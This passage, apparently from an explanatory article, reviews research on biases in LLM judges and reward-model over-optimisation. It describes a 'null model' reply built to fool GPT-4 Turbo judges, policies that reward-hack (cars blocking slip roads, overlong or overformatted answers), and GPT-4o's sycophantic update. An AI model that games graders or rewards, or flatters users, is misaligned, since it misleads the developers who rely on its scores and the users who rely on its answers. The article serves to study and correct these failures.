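Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 38% chance of winning on average. It gave other models' inferior answers about 33%, so only 5 points came from the answer being its own. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared. However, 12 points remained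 for the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

A more capable judge isn't necessarily fairer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. Stronger models were no less biased towards their own answers, and were sometimes more biased. Having the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

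A judge model can also favour answers from its own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, and no model judged its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 62.0%, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average, a difference of about 7.6 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's win rate for Qwen with its win rates for the other families would have overstated the bias, at 16 points, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four.

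Each of the four families had an advantage with its own judge, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaging 6.7. The advantage didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for the verdicts that two human raters agreed on for 248 of the pairs. The average advantage is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval 2 top ten they used for comparison.

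Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%. The simplest correction is to use a judge from an unrelated family, or a panel of judges from several families. But averaging the verdicts of Soumik's five judges would not remove the preference for markdown, because four of them strongly preferred it.

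### When the same model supplies the training data and judges the result

A judge can also favour a model from another family if that model was trained on the judge's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Mistral 7B on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o and another on answers by Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then each compared the two trained models on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

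Li and colleagues compared each teacher's win rate for its own student with the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student. The leakage score is how far the teacher's own rate is above that average, as a percentage of the average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
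|---|---|
| Same model, which wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| An older series from the same company | 2.8% |
| Same model, which only labelled preference pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

If the two students are evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means that each teacher, acting as judge, gives its own student about 62% of the wins. The score was close to zero when Llama 3.3 replaced Gemini, so the problem doesn't affect every pair of teachers. The study shows that each judge favored its own student more than the other judge did. It doesn't show which judge was closer to human preference, because no people compared the students.

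Many published DPO gains come from models trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and tested on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is the default judge. The table suggests that the resulting error is probably no more than two or three points, but many reported gains are no larger than that.

The judges seem to respond to style that their students have picked up. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small classifier could tell the students apart 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

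Li and colleagues also tested corrections on pairs of answers with human labels. GPT-4 was the judge, and it compared models that had learned from GPT models with other opponents. It wrongly favoured the GPT-trained models 17.8 points more often than it wrongly favoured their opponents. Changing the prompt didn't help (18.3 points), but calibrating the judge on a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3. Choosing an unrelated judge is easier than correcting a related one, provided developers disclose where their training data came from.

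### A reply that ignores the question

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that gives every question the same irrelevant reply, designed to mislead the judge. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo on all three benchmarks they tested.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
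| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Length control made the AlpacaEval result worse by raising the null model's win rate above its raw 76.9% because the model's reply was short.

Keeping the exact wording of the judge's instructions secret would give little protection. With a small open model as the judge, a reply developed on reworded versions of the instructions still reached a 92.1% win rate under the original ones. A filter for improbable text also failed to catch the replies consistently. Zheng and colleagues called on benchmark developers to build stronger defences against cheating.

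Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a reply by accident in a few steps, so we can infer little from this result about most published gains. But it shows that a high win rate alone isn't evidence that a model has answered the questions. Anyone who read a few of the null model's replies would see that it hadn't answered them.

### The best of many variants

Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, each with a true win rate of 50%. A test on 500 prompts has a standard error of 2.2 points, so some variants will score above 50% and others below. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score 53.4% on average. The best of 27 will score about 54.5%, and the best of 50 about 55%. When retested on 500 new prompts, the winner will score 50% on average.

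When the variants' true win rates differ, part of the measured gain is real. If those rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the highest-scoring of ten variants will have, on average, a measured win rate of about 54.9% and a true win rate of about 52.4%.

Testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best score can raise a win rate even when the judge is unbiased, so win rates based on human votes are affected too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million Chatbot Arena comparisons. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and that developers could choose which variant's score to publish. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

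They tested the effect by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical copies' scores were within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one. LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if the site had capacity.

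The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points with 10 variants, and in another about 50 points with 20. LMArena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

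LMArena's figure is plausible as an estimate of the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, an Arena score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high, or slightly less if some votes are ties. But the simulated variants also differed in true strength. LMArena considers it legitimate for a developer to find its best model by testing several variants. Even so, a developer that tests one variant is at a disadvantage against one that tests 27, whether or not luck inflates the winning score.

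Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a developer can test at once. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. New votes remove the error completely only if LMArena ignores the old ones. If it combines old and new votes, an error of 11 points after 3,000 votes will still be about 5.5 points after 3,000 more.

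New prompts also matter because a developer can raise a model's win rate on an automatic benchmark by training on similar prompts. Singh and colleagues raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% by increasing the share of Arena data in its training from zero to 70%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena-Hard uses a judge model, so this result doesn't show that the model would have gained as much in human votes.

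### Llama 4 Maverick

Sometimes the score is accurate but belongs to a different model from the one released for download. Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", according to a reader's comment quoting it on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

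LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that they showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced changes to its own policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions, and that the model's name on the site included "Experimental".

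Visitors did vote for the experimental version's answers, so the win rate didn't come from a machine's error in predicting their choices. They might have voted differently after checking the facts or reading more carefully, but nobody tested that. The episode does show that a win rate applies only to the exact version that produced the answers.

### How to check a reported gain

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method gives a model a win rate of 55% against the old version, based on 500 prompts and one judge model. Several checks would help a reader decide whether to believe it:

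1. **Read some of the answers.** Compare a random sample from both versions, and confirm that the tested version is the one on offer.
2. **Look at both orders.** The judge should have seen every pair both ways round. If most verdicts changed with the order, the win rate rests on only a few useful comparisons.
3. **Compare length and formatting.** If the new answers are longer or have more lists, recalculate the win rate on pairs that are similar in both respects.
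4. **Change the judge.** Find out which models wrote or labelled the training data, and repeat the test with a judge from a different family. A gain that falls from 5 points to 1 probably came mostly from the first judge's tastes.
5. **Count the attempts.** The best of 50 equally good variants would also score about 55%. The developers should disclose how many variants, checkpoints and settings they tried, then test the chosen one on new prompts.
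6. **Ask people.** Confirming a true win rate of 55% takes about 1,050 decisive human votes.

The first five checks take little effort, and a gain that fails any of them may not justify the effort of the sixth. Larger gains take far fewer votes to detect. If the new version's true win rate is 70%, about 66 decisive votes would be enough, so there is little reason for a paper that reports a gain of that size to rely on a judge model alone.

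## What happens to the agreement when the score is optimised hard?

Training a policy on a reward makes high-scoring answers more common, including answers that the reward wrongly scores highly. A reward that agrees well with people on a test set can therefore agree with them much less on the answers that training produces.

### Selecting on a noisy proxy

In the earlier example of range restriction, the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If we sample 1,000 answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, it will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the proxy and about 2.6 on true quality. The gap arises because the highest proxy score usually includes an error in that answer's favour. Selecting harder still improves true quality, which rises to about 3.1 with 10,000 answers.

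Now suppose the proxy has a fault that adds a random amount between 10 and 10,000 to the score of one answer in 1,000, whatever the answer's quality, because of something the answer contains.

| Answers sampled | True gain with normal errors only | True gain with the rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

A sample of 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one faulty answer, and if it does, a faulty answer wins. A sample of 10,000 almost certainly contains several, and the one with the biggest fault wins, so the winner's quality is only average. The fault lowers accuracy on random pairs by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is far too little for an ordinary validation set to detect.

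### Heavy-tailed errors

The fault resembles a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can't be relied on to protect a policy from such errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

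The proof uses a policy that nearly always behaves like the reference model but occasionally gives an answer with a very high score. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. Answers above that threshold score 1,500 on average, so a policy that gives them 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15. Its KL divergence is only 0.15, less than that of best-of-2. Giving answers that score above a million just once in 100,000 times produces the same gain, with a divergence of only 0.0003. The average score can therefore be as high as you like with almost no KL divergence, while true quality hardly changes. With normally distributed errors, a score 1,000 standard deviations above average is so rare that giving such answers 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

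Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality as far as you like. Independence is essential because normally distributed errors that average zero but affect only mediocre answers can still give those answers nearly all of the highest scores.

Kwa and colleagues then looked at two open reward models, whose scores were roughly normal in most tests, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens found one that scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but the language model had almost no chance of writing it. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. A better search might find a worse example. Still, heavy tails probably don't explain why optimising ordinary reward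 models lowers quality, and they suspect that the errors depend on quality.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline using a simulated true reward. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-N or PPO and tracked the true reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward closely followed these formulas:

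best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and β measures how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. This table uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N.

| d | KL divergence | Approximate N | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
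| 2 | 4 | 150 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

With these constants, choosing the best of 22,000 answers is no better than choosing the best of six. The curve for reinforcement learning bends more slowly because log d grows more slowly than d. But PPO also uses much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods have optimised.

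The best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward declined less. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence when the policy was increased from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters.

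Normally distributed noise alone can't produce a peak, as the first example showed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to patterns that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers past the length people prefer.

The proxies and the simulated true reward were all GPT-3 models, so they could share errors that people would notice. The curves also don't measure any difference between the labels and what people want. In the study by Rafailov and colleagues, the reinforcement learning formula also fitted the win rates of DPO-style methods.

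### How much does more preference data help?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but they had no clean formula for the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit has two parts because improvement depends on both how far the policy is allowed to move and how much information the comparisons give about which answers are better. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among them.

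If p = 1, raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit from 4.2σ to 5.2σ, so a hundred times as much data allows about a quarter more improvement. The useful KL divergence grows from 8.7 to 13.3, and a policy that exceeds the useful divergence for its data risks over-optimisation.

The derivation treats answers as unrelated, while a real reward model can apply what it learned from one answer to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated true reward. They used it to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The highest true reward reached with each proxy grew roughly with the square root of log M, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. Plain log M fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the diminishing returns are better established than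 the exact formula. The team selected or reweighted answers from the original model and did not train a policy, so the result may not carry over to PPO.

### When does over-optimisation become reward hacking?

In the best-of-N table, the policy at d = 3 is past its peak but still better than the original model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wouldn't call this reward hacking. Their definition has two conditions:

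1. The proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation on the behaviour of the reference policy.
2. A policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy does.

The first condition excludes scores that were never sensible targets. The second sets a threshold, which the policy in the table would cross just after d = 4. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than an earlier one by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is safe only if it amounts to a rescaled copy of the true reward.

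In one of their examples, a policy controls a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulator. With normal human driving, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher, so speed seems a reasonable proxy. A policy trained to maximise average speed made its cars block the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway moved faster, but the cars behind the blockage stayed stuck on the slip roads.

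If r is the correlation under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the new policy's answers, minus 1. Like KL divergence, it measures how far the policy has moved, but it grows much faster when the policy favours answers that were once very rare.

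For r = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.44 standard deviations for best-of-4 and 0.19 for best-of-16. For best-of-32, the correlation alone is not enough to guarantee a gain, though there may well be one. The formula is one way to calculate how far a validation result extends beyond the answers it was measured on.

The result also depends on measuring the correlation correctly. The rare fault from the first example would cut the correlation from 0.8 to about 0.004, because a few enormous scores would account for most of the proxy's variance. But a test on 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no faulty answer, in which case the measured correlation would still be near 0.8.

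### KL penalties

In the same paper's language model experiment, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.4. Optimising the proxy with no penalty lowered the score to 9.2, while a well-chosen KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.9. These are medians of five runs. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between the KL runs, though the chi-squared runs were more consistent.

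The chi-squared penalty has a clearer advantage with heavy tails. In the earlier example, the policy that gave one-in-a-billion answers 1% of the time had a KL divergence of 0.15, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. The penalty did keep the policy closer to the starting model, which is useful if the policy would otherwise go past the point where the true reward peaks. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Developers who use a KL penalty still need some outside measure of quality to decide how strong to make it.

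### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed more cautious ways to combine the scores. It either took the lowest score in the group or subtracted a penalty when the scores differed, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025).

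That work tested ensembles with simulated labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference labels for summaries and helpful dialogue, and added a third task on factual consistency. They trained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, then made five reward models from each. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. On summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

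The reward models agreed much less about which answers were best. Two reward models built from different base language models chose different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. Their rankings of the policy's answers also grew further apart during RLHF, especially with a weak KL penalty. So a policy can become fitted to how one reward model scores answers, even though that model's test accuracy is similar to the others'.

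Ensembles gave better results than single reward models, particularly when their members were built from different base language models, but they didn't prevent every kind of reward hacking. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Policies trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. All members of an ensemble had learned from the same data to score these patterns highly, so combining their scores didn't correct the error. People labelled the training data, but a larger reward model and PaLM 2, a Google language model, evaluated the trained policies.

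Averaging reward models helps less when they share errors. Suppose each model's score has a correlation of 0.8 with quality, and half of the error variance is shared across models. Averaging five models raises the correlation to about 0.86, and adding more can't raise it above about 0.88.

Running five reward models also takes more computation than running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that need less, such as several scoring layers on one shared network, or a single reward model made by averaging the weights of several. However, Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that ensembles that share a network may also share more mistakes.

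### Fresh labels during training

Collecting new labels on the policy's current answers attacks the problem more directly, because people can mark down the answers that the old reward overrated. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit from their formula. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 0.8, β = 0.2 and d = 3, one stage gives a gain of 1.7 and four stages give 2.6. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers tested. The formula also implies that the highest achievable gain grows in proportion to the number of stages, so that a hundred stages would multiply it by a hundred. It must stop holding at some point. Even where it holds, fresh labels reduce only the β term, and ordinary noise in the reward would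 still make the proxy overstate the gain from the beginning.

### Removing a known bias

When developers know that a reward favours long answers, they can subtract a penalty for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested how the policy responds to such a penalty by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a public reward model. The runs used either no length penalty or a penalty at one of two strengths, with four random seeds for each setting.

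| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam didn't change, which suggests that it hadn't lost its knowledge. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty was responsible, not RLHF in general. This is probably because expressions of doubt lengthen an answer and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so removing doubt both reduced the penalty and raised the reward model's score.

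A developer who checked only length would count this as a success. The paper proves that even a much more thorough test on a fixed set of answers can't show which effect the correction has. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward, the same correction and the same test answers, but different reference policies. In one case the correction works cleanly, in another it works but also changes a second bias, in the third it shifts the problem to another bias, and in the fourth it removes something useful. Every test score is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward of every test answer.

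The remedy is to optimise against the corrected reward, using best-of-N or a short training run, and examine the resulting answers. The researchers recommend measuring at least length, confidence, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and correctness. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found that none reported enough of this evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another. That doesn't mean the corrections failed, and a new bias may be less harmful than the old one. But developers who test only for the old bias can't know whether a new one has replaced it, or how harmful the new one is.

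### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company had measured before the release.

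The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of real users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the positive results, despite the testers' doubts. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it would in future block releases over such concerns even when the user tests look good.

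A better model of users' immediate reactions might not have helped, because those reactions were part of the problem. People may enjoy an agreeable answer without wanting an assistant that agrees with everything. The account gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed compared with the other changes.

### A reward that favoured goblins

A later case at the same company is less serious but better measured. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

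To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with these words. Developers applied this reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy character, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion when it wasn't. OpenAI then found many of these mentions in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, so a quirk encouraged by one reward could pass into a later model through its training data.

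Nobody intended the reward to favour goblins, and a test of whether it detected a playful style could easily have missed the problem. Users and employees noticed the pattern before anyone audited the reward.

Developers can look for such gaps earlier by applying a trusted measure to the policy's answers throughout training, while keeping that measure out of the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this in their mathematics experiment by checking every answer against the known solution. The gap between their reward and the answers' actual correctness stayed stable for 100 training steps. Open-ended questions have no known solution, so the trusted measure would have to be human votes on fresh samples. OpenAI's accounts describe user trials, complaints and audits, but don't include a comparison of the reward with human judgements over the course of training in either case.
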